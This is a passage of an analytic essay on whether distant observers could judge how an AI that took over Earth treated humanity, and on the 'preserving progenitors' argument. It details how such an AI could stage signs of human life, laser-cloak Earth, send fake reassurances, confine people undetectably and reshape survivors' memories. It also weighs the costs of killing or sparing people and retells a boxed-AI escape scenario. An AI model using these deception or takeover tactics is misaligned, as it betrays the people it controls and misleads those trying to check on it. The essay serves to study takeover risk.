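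| Radio beams | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Farming gases | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Natural nitrogen dioxide | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Breathable air | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All four multiplied together | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.015 | 0.0005 |
| Probability before the observations | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Probability afterwards | 47% | 49% | 3% | 0.1% |

To get the last row, the observer divides each product by the total of all four, because the histories started out equally likely.

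The observer is now about 96% confident that people are alive, up from 50%, but it has learned almost nothing about whether they are free. The ratio between thriving and confinement is 0.96, and the small preference for confinement comes entirely from a guess that confined people would travel less and so cause slightly less nitrogen dioxide.

Even the observer's confidence that people are alive depends heavily on how likely an AI would be to keep farms running on an empty planet. If that chance were 50% instead of 10%, the probability that people were alive would fall to 85%. The observer has no good way to choose between these figures without knowing what the AI wanted from the farms.

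Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the results are independent within each history, which is doubtful. An AI that had moved its industry into space might need more radio beams and burn less fuel on Earth, so radio and nitrogen dioxide would partly reflect the same decision. If the observer counted them as separate evidence, it would be too confident.

The observer's judgement of whether humans were free would therefore depend largely on its prior beliefs. If it began by thinking confinement was nine times as likely as thriving, it would still think so after all four measurements. An observer that had seen other AIs confine their creators might condemn Earth's AI for what those AIs did, and one that had seen only kind AIs might trust it without good reason. Earth's AI could do little to change either opinion by altering the planet's gases.

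More clues would help only if they were more likely in one case than the other. If each new clue were 1.2 times as likely under thriving as under confinement, an observer starting from even odds would need 17 independent clues to become 95% confident that people were thriving. Regional variety might be one such clue, because free communities could make different choices about lighting, farming and building, while an AI managing everyone might standardize them. But people can also agree on a single good solution, and an AI could run several kinds of camp.

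### Why bad news is easier to confirm

An observer could more easily rule out good treatment than establish it. For example, if each history starts at 25%, the probabilities in the table imply that finding breathable air would raise the chance that people were thriving to only 28%, because the air would probably be breathable in the other histories too.

Finding unbreathable air would change the observer's estimate much more. The chance of unbreathable air is 1% if people are thriving, 10% if they are confined and 40% if industry is running without them. Finding it would cut the probability of thriving from 25% to 2%, but the overall chance of finding it is only about 13%. The observer would more likely find breathable air, which would slightly raise the probability that people are thriving.

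Some disasters would be even clearer. Stevens and colleagues consider self-copying machines that consume living things, a scenario often called "grey goo". They cite an estimate that such machines could convert about a quarter of Earth's biomass within weeks. The resulting dust might stay visible for several thousand years, and the planet could brighten sharply when sunlight struck it head-on, as the Moon does. An observer that had already seen Earth's forests and oceans would have little reason to think people were doing well, but one that started watching later might mistake Earth for a naturally dusty planet.

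An observer could also mistake a good outcome for a bad one. In Out of Eden, many people live away from Earth, and a population that had moved into space and let the planet return to nature could look from a distance like one that had died. The observer might then punish an AI that had done what people asked. To avoid this, the observer would have to search the rest of the solar system for habitats and work out whether anyone lived in them.

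Confinement is the hardest mistreatment to rule out. An AI could lock eight billion people in their own cities, feed them from the same fields as before and leave the street lights on, all without faking anything a telescope can measure.

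## Checking for concealment and staged evidence

An AI that controlled Earth would also control most of the light that observers use to study the planet, because it would run the transmitters, street lamps and factories, as well as anything it built in space. It couldn't change light that had already left Earth, but it could switch sources off, keep them running to mislead observers, or imitate them.

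An AI that had killed everyone might stage signs of human life, or it might hide its technology to make Earth look like a planet without a civilization. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, assumes that a sufficiently advanced civilization could stay hidden if it wanted to, partly by making its activities look natural. He quotes Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which astronomers assume every source is natural unless it is clearly artificial, and have so many theories that they can explain almost anything they see. An AI could exploit that habit to avoid being noticed.

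### Keeping up appearances on an empty planet

An AI could maintain many signs of human life without any people, often just by leaving equipment switched on. The power requirements in this table would be small compared with the roughly 20 trillion watts humans now use.

| Sign of human life | How the AI could keep it up | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-mast leakage | Leave the masts transmitting | 4 billion watts at the peak |
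| City lights | Leave the lamps on | 18 billion watts of light |
| Nitrogen dioxide | Keep burning fuel | 32 million tonnes of nitrogen a year |
| CFCs | Make them and let them leak | 220,000 tonnes a year |

The mast figure is the peak leakage that Sheikh and colleagues used. Distant observers couldn't decode the calls, so the masts could transmit random numbers instead. A timer could make the traffic rise and fall with the hours when people used to be awake.

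The lighting figure follows from *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, which puts today's city lighting at 71 millionths of a watt per square metre, averaged over the planet. Over the dark half of Earth, that comes to about 18 billion watts of light, though the lamps would use several times as much electricity. CFC levels are easy to maintain because the gases last for decades. The air holds about 17 million tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, and only a little over 1% breaks down each year.

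Faking the gases from farming would take more work. The AI would have to keep releasing short-lived ammonia, along with methane and nitrous oxide, in believable proportions. It could do this from factories, or it could leave automated farms running, which would also look right in a picture.

Crawford thinks a rich biosphere would be among the hardest things for a civilization to hide. It would also be hard to fake, but it wouldn't show whether people had survived, since Earth's forests would grow with or without them. He also thinks a spacefaring civilization could not avoid scattering debris. Starlight would push tiny specks of unusual alloys out of its planetary system, and searchers elsewhere might find them in the soil of their own moons. Specks from Earth would show that someone had used technology there, but not whether people were still alive. They would also take 100,000 years to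 travel ten light-years at 30 kilometres per second.

### Hiding heat

Waste heat is harder to control than gases or radio waves, but the AI might not need to hide it on Earth, because industry on today's scale gives off too little heat for a distant observer to notice.

A swarm of collectors around the Sun would be much more conspicuous. Once it had settled into steady operation, its energy budget would have to balance, as the Ĝ survey's 2014 paper sets out:

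starlight absorbed + energy from other sources = heat given off + energy sent out in other forms

The other forms could include radio beams, lasers or neutrinos, which are particles that pass through almost anything. But for a swarm at 290 K powered by sunlight at 5,800 K, at least 290/5,800 of the energy, or 5%, must leave as heat. A careful observer might already notice a swarm that captured 0.01% of the Sun's light, and a full swarm that gave off only the minimum 5% would still emit 500 times as much heat as that.

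*Sunscreen* (Lacki 2018) lists ways waste heat could escape notice. A civilization might run its structures at temperatures that searches don't cover, turn the heat into neutrinos, dump it into black holes, store the energy, or beam the heat away from the observer. Nobody knows how to build most of the machinery needed, and storage would eventually fill up. Beaming is possible under known physics, but the mirrors or lenses have to grow as the beam narrows. Squeezing a swarm's heat into 1% of the sky would take about a hundred times the area, and observers in that 1% would see a source a hundred times as bright.

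Keeping just one direction dark could be easier if the AI could stop the side facing the observer from warming up. The search by Curtis and colleagues assumes that swarms don't favour any direction. That is reasonable across the billions of stars in a galaxy, but less so for a single swarm whose builder is trying to conceal something.

### Cloaking Earth with lasers

*A Cloaking Device for Transiting Planets* (Kipping and Teachey, 2016) describes how to hide a planet from observers who would otherwise see it cross its star. During a transit, Earth blocks about 84 millionths of the Sun's light. Lasers on Earth's night side would shine at the observer throughout the transit, brightening and dimming to replace the missing light, so the Sun's brightness would appear constant.

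The power needed is

P = L × (r/R)² × λ² / 2D²

where *L* is the Sun's output, *r* and *R* are the radii of Earth and the Sun, λ is the laser's wavelength and *D* is the width of the laser array. For a wavelength of 600 nanometres and an array ten metres wide:

P = (3.83 × 10²⁶) × (8.4 × 10⁻⁵) × (1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 58 million watts

The last term is tiny because the lasers send all their light in one direction while the Sun shines everywhere. The observer's distance doesn't matter, since sunlight and laser light thin out at the same rate. Hiding less, or fooling a simpler telescope, takes less power:

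| What the lasers hide | Peak power |
|---|---|
| The transit, at every wavelength | 250 million watts |
| The transit, from a telescope like Kepler, which measured a star's total brightness across a range of visible colours | 30 million watts |
| The whole atmosphere, leaving what looks like bare rock | 1 million watts |
| Only oxygen and ozone, the main signs of life | 160,000 watts |

These figures are probably four times too high, because the derivation treats the width of the observer's telescope as its radius when counting sunlight. Even the published 58 million watts averages only 87,000 watts over a year, about what the solar panels on the International Space Station supply. At that rate, hiding Earth from observers at all 1,402 stars where its transits are now visible would take about 120 million watts, far less than a large power station produces.

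However, the AI would have to know where the observer's planet was in its orbit, because at 32.6 light-years the beam would be less than 0.2 au wide. A telescope elsewhere in the same system could see an ordinary transit. The AI could widen the beam to cover an orbit the size of Earth's, but this would take about 130 times the power.

The AI would also need to know which wavelengths the observer was using, because each laser emits only one colour. Kipping and Teachey estimate that fooling an observer who used one of the James Webb Space Telescope's spectrographs would take about 6,000 lasers, and a higher-resolution spectrograph would require more.

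Earth would also keep tugging at the Sun, so an observer who measured the Sun's slight wobble could infer that a planet was there. Kipping and Teachey think a wobble without a transit might look suspicious, but it would prove little on its own, since most planets never pass between their star and a given observer. Someone who had recorded Earth's transits in earlier centuries would have more reason to be suspicious when they stopped.

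Hiding only the signs of life avoids this problem, because the planet still appears to transit. Kipping and Teachey expect direct imaging to reveal the concealment, since Earth's reflected light would still show oxygen.

But lasers might fool that telescope too. Earth looks about seven billion times fainter than the Sun, so by the same formula a ten-metre array would need only about 100 watts to match the planet's brightness, and about 30 millionths of a watt to match all of today's city lights. Widening the beam to cover an orbit the size of Earth's at 32.6 light-years would raise the power needed to match the city lights to 4 thousandths of a watt, about the output of a laser pointer. The real lamps give off 18 billion watts, but their light spreads in all directions.

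A laser can only add light, so it couldn't cancel Earth's waste heat. It could hide oxygen by filling in the dark band that oxygen leaves in a spectrum, but to fake oxygen, it would have to brighten the wavelengths on either side of the band. To aim a fake at one observer, the AI would also have to know where that observer is, so a civilization that kept its telescopes secret would still see Earth as it is.

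### Messages saying that people are well

The AI could also tell observers that people were thriving. In two of the ten futures in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, people run radio beacons that broadcast continuously in all directions. According to the paper, the Square Kilometre Array could detect a 100-billion-watt beacon from 32.6 light-years in 50 milliseconds, and a one-billion-watt beacon in 8.5 minutes. The paper's formula leaves out the factor of 4π that accounts for the signal spreading over a sphere. Detection time is proportional to the square of that factor, so the correct figures are about 8 seconds and 22 hours.

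A hundred billion watts is about 0.5% of the power humans use today. From a beacon that strong, the array could in principle receive about 6 bits per second, or 25 megabytes a year, which is enough for a long message with pictures. Aiming at one star would take much less power. The 70-metre dishes that send commands to spacecraft concentrate their power about 21 million times, so one of them could match the beacon's brightness with about 5,000 watts, roughly what two electric kettles use.

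Kipping and Teachey suggest aiming lasers at observers who see Earth's transits, to cancel only the gradual start and end of each transit. The Sun would then seem to dim and brighten abruptly, which no known natural object could cause. This would take less than 1,000 watts, averaged over the year.

A reassuring message is weak evidence because it is so easy to send. An AI that had killed everyone could send the same message and would have a strong reason to. Suppose an AI that looked after people had a 90% chance of sending it and one that had killed everyone had an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, so an observer who began at 50% would end up only 53% confident that people were well.

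Adding detail to a message would not do much to show that it was genuine. The AI would have humanity's film archives and could generate new footage. It could also answer questions in the style of any person, and each exchange would take decades or centuries. If humans had published a cryptographic key before the takeover, a signed message would show only that the sender had access to the matching secret key, which the AI could have stolen or forced someone to use.

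Some observers might not answer the message. Korhonen (2013) points out in *MAD with aliens?* that a fearful civilization has to consider whether a message is a trap meant to lure out and destroy hostile civilizations. The AI could not tell from their silence whether anyone had believed the message.

Reading the message could be dangerous too. Hippke and Learned (2018) argue in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* that nobody can be certain of making a complex message safe. A civilization could print plain text or a simple picture and study it on paper, so that only its meaning could do harm. Anything much larger needs a computer. Even TeX, a system for typesetting equations, is a full programming language, and the unpacking instructions that come with a compressed message are also code.

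Hippke and Learned imagine a message that contains an AI. The receivers run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for a little more computing power, then makes a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying of the disease. If the AI has a fixed chance of escaping each year, it will get out eventually. A civilization that accepts no risk would therefore have to destroy the message. Hippke and Learned would still read it, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large.

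An observer following the cautious policy would have only text and pictures, which are the easiest to fake. A simulated human mind that could describe its own life might seem more convincing, but the observer would have to run software that the suspected AI supplied.

### Comparing the evidence

An observer who didn't trust any single source could compare several. Sheikh and colleagues think independent lines of evidence will be critical for confirming technosignatures, and Vidal and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of observation. Such a comparison would catch a careless fake, such as signs of busy phone networks and bright cities on a planet whose air had become unbreathable.

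Comparing sources would work less well against a careful AI. If a fake had a 20% chance of passing each of four independent checks, it would pass all four about once in 600 attempts. But one AI would control all the sources, and if it could fake one well, it could probably fake the others. In 1944 the Allies misled Germany about where they would land in France by arranging for dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and reports from double agents to support the same false story.

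Observers in different directions from Earth could expose a laser or heat beam aimed at only one of them by comparing observations, but this would be slow. Two observers 65 light-years from Earth on opposite sides are 130 light-years apart, so if the AI took over in year *T*, one would see the takeover in *T* + 65 and the other would receive its report in *T* + 195. A single observer could get some of the same benefit much sooner by scattering telescopes around its planetary system, if some were outside the beam. Neither method would expose lamps left on in an empty city, because they would look the same from every side.

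A fake would be harder to sustain under long observation. Loeb and Turner (2011), in *Detection Technique for Artificially-Illuminated Objects in the Outer Solar System and Beyond*, note that real city lights look brightest when a planet's dark side faces the observer, which is when reflected sunlight looks dimmest. Passing clouds would also dim the lights at irregular times. A laser that failed to copy these changes would stand out. However, the test requires a night side about as bright as the day side, and Earth's is more than a million times too dim.

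Mistakes would also accumulate. If a fake had a 1% chance of a noticeable error each year, the chance of at least one would reach 63% after a century. But a capable AI might make far fewer errors, and a planet with nothing faked can also have strange years, since a solar storm could black out a continent.

Checking the energy budget would be most useful for finding a large hidden structure. Suppose a swarm of solar collectors captured 10% of the Sun's light, and the AI used about 300 billion watts of lasers to replace the missing light for one observer. The Sun would look normal in visible light, but the swarm's waste heat would add infrared equal to 10% of the Sun's normal output. The observer might at first attribute the excess to a background galaxy, but would know that something was adding heat. The same check would not detect that Earth had no people if its industry stayed at an ordinary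 scale.

All these checks test whether a source is what it appears to be, so they would not reveal that people were alive but confined, because the farms, phones and lights would be genuine. A message saying that everyone was well might also come from real people who knew they would be punished for complaining.

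## Whether such evidence could change what an AI does

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if it thought someone powerful could find out how it had treated them. Supporters of this idea call the policy "preserving progenitors", because people are the AI's makers. They have in mind a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, that is strong enough to do as it likes on Earth. The argument goes as follows:

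- The AI can't be sure it is alone. On the grabby aliens model, it should even expect to meet other expanding civilizations eventually.
- Anyone it meets will have to decide whether to trust it. How it treated its creators is a clue to how it behaves towards those who can't stop it.
- If it killed them, others might attack it or shut it out of alliances and trade. Some of the others might be AIs that still serve their own creators.
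- Killing everyone is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can still change its mind.
- Sparing people costs very little compared with what the AI could lose, so it is worth doing as insurance.

No aliens have to exist for this to work. The AI only has to think that they might.

Supporters claim only that the argument might give people some more time. They accept that "preserved" people could have barely enough to live on and no say in the future. They also admit that people's well-being may be very hard to verify, and that an AI might use fewer resources by killing everyone and fabricating the evidence. Their best answer is that an AI that had actually kept people alive would want others to be able to check, so it might welcome visitors or keep lasting records.

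Earlier versions were letters to a future AI. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) offers the AI a deal in which distant observers, including aliens, would see it as benevolent if it preserved human values. He estimates that a message like his has about a 1% chance of making a dangerous AI safer.

An AI might also spare people because it suspects that it is being tested in a simulation, as Matolcsi (2024) argues in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Or it might spare them because it expects AIs that reason as it does to make the same choice. Neither motive depends on light from Earth reaching distant observers.

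### Norms among advanced civilizations

Bostrom argues that distant civilizations might have norms about how an AI treats humanity. His "cosmic host" is whoever has the most power at the largest scale, which could mean galaxy-wide civilizations, AIs, gods, or, if our world is a simulation, the people running it. Its members might develop shared norms because advanced minds come to want similar things, because they deal with each other directly, or because each acts on predictions of what the others will do. Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI to follow such norms as far as this serves its interests.

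He doesn't say that these norms would protect an AI's creators. He thinks the host might care most about whether a new AI is cooperative and whether limited resources could satisfy its goals. The host might see killing everyone on Earth as a sign that an AI was uncooperative, but it might not. If most civilizations lose control of their AIs, and those AIs all end up with the same goal, a host made up of them could welcome another one.

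Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, but most of his reasons don't imply that anyone is close enough to see Earth. They involve simulators, other universes, or regions of this universe too far away for light to have traveled between them and Earth. He considers it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains another civilization.

### Announcing a rule in advance

Two LessWrong contributors proposed asking aliens to treat an AI as it had treated its creators. They wanted to make this a norm. Their message would also promise that humans would do the same for any AI the listeners built, and would warn them not to run any code from Earth until they had checked that a hostile AI wasn't in charge.

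One proposal is to aim the message at the Andromeda galaxy, partly because one beam would cover many stars. An AI would have to wait five million years to learn whether anyone there had heard it. The text would probably also end up in the AI's training data and might make the AI take aliens more seriously.

A commenter objected that the distance and the energy needed made success incredibly unlikely. The energy may be less of a problem than it sounds. A transmitter as strong as Arecibo's would look about 44,000 times fainter from Andromeda than from 12,000 light-years away, and at that distance the Square Kilometre Array could in principle receive only about nine bits a year from it. But an array with 44,000 times its area, roughly 1,400 square kilometres (a little less than Greater London), could receive a bit about every 80 seconds. A 1,000-character message would take just over a week,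 if someone built the transmitter and kept it pointed the right way.

Another objection was that the broadcast would make no difference, because any aliens with probes near Earth would already know what was happening and could tell younger civilizations themselves. One of the proposers replied that the main audience is the AI. He compared the broadcast to shouting out of an open window that a man in the room is about to kill you. You don't know whether the police are outside, but you hope to affect what the man does.

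The man in that example also has to worry about police who respond to shouting. An AI would know that humans had sent the message without knowing who was listening, so it would learn nothing new about whether aliens exist. The promise to treat other civilizations' AIs in the same way is also weak, because humans could not keep it if an AI had taken over, which is when the rule is supposed to protect them.

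### When sparing people pays

The AI's choice depends on a few quantities:

- *p* is the chance that an observer exists and acts on what it learns.
- *V* is what a good reputation would be worth, as a share of the AI's resources.
- *h*, *b* and *s* are the chances that the observer judges the AI benign if it spares people, destroys them openly, or destroys them and stages signs of life.
- *c* and *f* are the costs of sparing people and of staging the evidence, also as shares of its resources.

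| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Spare people | *p* × *V* × *h* − *c* |
| Destroy them openly | *p* × *V* × *b* |
| Destroy them and stage signs of life | *p* × *V* × *s* − *f* |

Sparing people therefore beats destroying them openly if

p × V × (h − b) > c

and beats staging if

p × V × (h − s) > c − f

Take *c* to be Earth's share of the Sun's light, or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Suppose a good reputation is worth 1% of the AI's resources, and sparing people raises the chance of a benign verdict by ten percentage points compared with open destruction. Then *p* has to exceed

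4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ / (0.01 × 0.1) = 4.5 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in 2.2 million. The 1% and the ten points are guesses, but they show why supporters think that mere uncertainty could be enough. An AI that had explored only one planetary system would have trouble justifying a lower figure than that.

Keeping people alive could also take far fewer resources than the sunlight. Turchin calculates that housing everyone in space stations, at ten tonnes of material per person, would take less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter easily available in the inner solar system. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, suggests that keeping people only as computer copies of their brains might use about a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources.

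These savings make survival more likely but give people less to hope for. An AI with no other reason to be kind would choose whichever arrangement used the fewest resources and still satisfied observers, and that might involve very few people. A rebuttal to *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, another letter to AI, accepts some of the letter's arguments as reasons to keep some humans, but not to keep anything like their present numbers.

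Free people might also be a threat. If leaving them free carried a one-in-a-billion chance that they would build a rival AI that took everything from the first one, the expected loss would be more than twice the loss from giving up the sunlight. The AI could reduce this risk by confining people, which distant observers would struggle to detect. Fear for its reputation would therefore give the AI much more reason to keep people alive than to let them thrive.

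### When a fake would work as well

If the observer can't tell evidence of real people from staged evidence, *h* equals *s* and the left side of the second formula is zero. Sparing people is then a better choice for the AI than staging the evidence only if it takes fewer resources.

It probably isn't. If the masts, lamps and other equipment left running used 100 billion watts, *f* would be less than a millionth of *c*. But a convincing fake may also need oceans and forests. To show them to observers in every direction, the AI would have to leave Earth in sunlight, and it would then already be giving up most of the energy it would lose by sparing people. Real people, who now use 20 trillion watts, would add only about 5 parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output to that loss.

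The table assumes that *V* is still 1% and that real people are one percentage point more likely than the fake to earn a benign verdict.

| What the AI would do instead | Extra cost of real people | Chance of an observer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Earth dark and aim a fake at one observer | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 220,000 |
| Leave Earth in sunlight with machines but no people | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 in 2 billion |

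So even an observer with only a slight ability to spot fakes might change the AI's choice, especially if the AI expected several observers in different directions. Older civilizations might be much better at spotting fakes, and the AI would have no way to find out how good their instruments were.

If fakes are easy to make, observers could also give no credit for signs of life. Both *h* and *s* would then fall towards *b*, and the AI would gain nothing from sparing people or pretending to.

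### How long the reward takes

Any reward would arrive slowly. If the observer is *d* light-years away and the AI values each year's delay at a loss of *r*, a reward that takes 2*d* years is worth only

V × (1 − r)²ᵈ

The table shows how much of the reward's value would remain at three rates of impatience. The first three waits are for a reply at the speed of light, and the last is for the earliest likely meeting with a grabby civilization.

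| Wait | 1% a year | 0.1% a year | One part in a million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 years (65 light-years away) | 27% | 88% | 99.99% |
| 2,000 years (1,000 light-years away) | Two billionths | 14% | 99.8% |
| 5 million years (Andromeda) | Practically none | Practically none | 0.7% |
| 200 million years | Practically none | Practically none | Practically none |

With the values used earlier, an AI that discounted the future by 1% a year would ignore an observer 1,000 light-years away even if it were certain that the observer existed and would act.

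An impatient AI would also lose more by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks the main loss would come from delayed industrial growth, probably by less than a month. An AI that discounts the future by 1% a year would lose about 0.08% of everything it wants from a month's delay, nearly two million times what it would lose by giving up the sunlight. In the earlier example, it wouldn't accept that loss for a good reputation 65 light-years away, even if it were certain of being watched.

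A perfectly patient AI would lose very little by waiting. On Ord's figures, about three of the 20 billion galaxies still within reach are lost each year, so a month's delay would put only about one 80-billionth of them out of reach. The argument therefore works best for an AI with very long-term goals, and nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would have such goals.

The AI's uncertainty might not last either. Bostrom points out that some self-interested reasons to follow cosmic norms may depend on kinds of ignorance that a better-informed civilization wouldn't have. If the AI explored widely and found nobody, *p* would fall. But the share of its energy that it gave up by leaving Earth in sunlight would fall too. If it had a thousand stars like the Sun, that share would be only a thousandth as large. Whether people stayed safe would depend on whether *p* or that share fell faster.

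### Why a tiny price might go unpaid

Yudkowsky warns in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that being able to afford something is no reason to buy it. He compares Earth's share of sunlight to $77 from the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but he won't send it to you unless he wants to, and he could spend $77 on far more things than he has money for.

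Yudkowsky was answering people who think AI will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. A commenter raised a different argument, about reputation, by asking whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. Another commenter replied that to such an AI, humans would be more like rocks than like a mother, because they couldn't negotiate with it. The first commenter answered that Earth's AI couldn't know whether other AIs would see humans that way.

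Yudkowsky's warning means that a small *c* doesn't help if the other side of the formula is zero. It could be zero because the observers don't care, and even observers who do care might put other interests first. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling and won in March 2014, and the two countries signed a major trade agreement that July. An alien civilization might likewise disapprove of what had happened to humans and still trade with the AI responsible.

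The AI might also never act on such a small incentive. Greenblatt notes that human organizations are bad at serving very small priorities unrelated to their main work, though he thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better. He lists payment from aliens as one of several possible reasons to keep people alive, and doesn't estimate how much difference it would make by itself.

Another reader compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it sensible to believe in God. A familiar reply is that some other god might punish you for believing. Similarly, some observers might prefer a ruthless partner, or see an AI that keeps useless dependants as weak. If a one-in-2.2-million chance of a kind observer is enough to sway the AI, an equal chance of an equally influential ruthless one would cancel it. It is hard to see how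 anyone could show which kind of observer is more likely.

Turchin answers that killing people by mistake is more serious than sparing them by mistake, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later, while one that kills them can't undo it. This gives an AI a good reason to wait while it learns more, but it wouldn't protect people once the AI had finished learning.

### What a cheap act proves

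Sparing people might also give observers little reason to trust the AI, because almost any AI could do it without giving up much. Suppose 99% of trustworthy AIs spare their creators, and 90% of untrustworthy ones do too, in order to look good. An observer who initially thought an AI had a 50% chance of being trustworthy would raise that to only 52% after seeing that it had spared its creators.

But by the same figures, open destruction would badly damage an AI's reputation. Only 1% of trustworthy AIs would do it, compared with 10% of the others, so the observer's confidence would drop to 9%. The gap between *h* and *b* would be 43 percentage points, almost all of it from the confidence lost by killing people rather than the confidence gained by sparing them. An AI might therefore reasonably spare people to avoid a bad reputation, even if it had no hope of earning a good one.

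The AI could try to earn more trust from distant observers by being more generous. Turchin asks for a millionth of the AI's resources, about 2,200 times what it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. But the observers couldn't easily see whether the extra resources reached people, so the AI might gain little trust by giving them.

### Meeting the survivors

Living people would be much better evidence if the observers eventually came to Earth, or met the AI elsewhere with humans aboard, because the observers could examine people's bodies and talk to them in private. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023), the letter that prompted the rebuttal, suggests that humans could serve as ambassadors to biologically evolved aliens. It adds that such aliens might be able to use Earth's old signals, or their own observations of the planet, to tell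 survivors from humans the AI had recently recreated.

The possibility of a visit is a serious answer to the problem of weak evidence, because the AI would have to worry about what visitors might find, even if they could see little from home. Old light would help the visitors even if it showed very little about individuals. For example, if their records showed Earth's farms and cities disappearing for a century, they would have a reason to ask the people they met what had happened.

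But the AI could prepare for the visit. It could teach people a false history, or alter their brains so that they sincerely said they were happy. It might also keep only a small population until visitors seemed likely. Under the grabby aliens model, the wait could be 200 million years, more than 600 times as long as our species has existed. After that long under the AI's control, people might not know that their ancestors had lived differently.

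### Inspecting each other's minds

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AIs will probably be able to check each other's honesty by inspecting each other's minds. If that proved difficult, the AIs might redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or together build a third AI to represent them both. If this is right, other AIs would learn little from how Earth's AI had treated humans that they couldn't learn directly.

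Supporters of preserving progenitors reply that it is dangerous for an AI to let a stranger inspect its mind. Doing so could reveal its plans, abilities and weaknesses, and a more advanced stranger might show it a false mind in return. Surviving humans would be evidence that the AI could offer without exposing itself. Inspection from another star would also be difficult, because Earth's AI could transmit a copy of itself, but the receivers couldn't tell whether the same program was running on Earth.

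If inspection worked, its effect would depend on what the other AIs wanted to know. Those that only wanted a reliable trading partner could examine the AI's present goals and ignore its past. Those that cared about humans could search its memories for how it had treated them. Staged evidence would fool those AIs less often, so *s* would fall below *h*. Because the search could also reveal that the AI had confined people, it would have a reason to let them thrive as well as live. It might try to erase the memories first, but then it would have to explain why they were missing.
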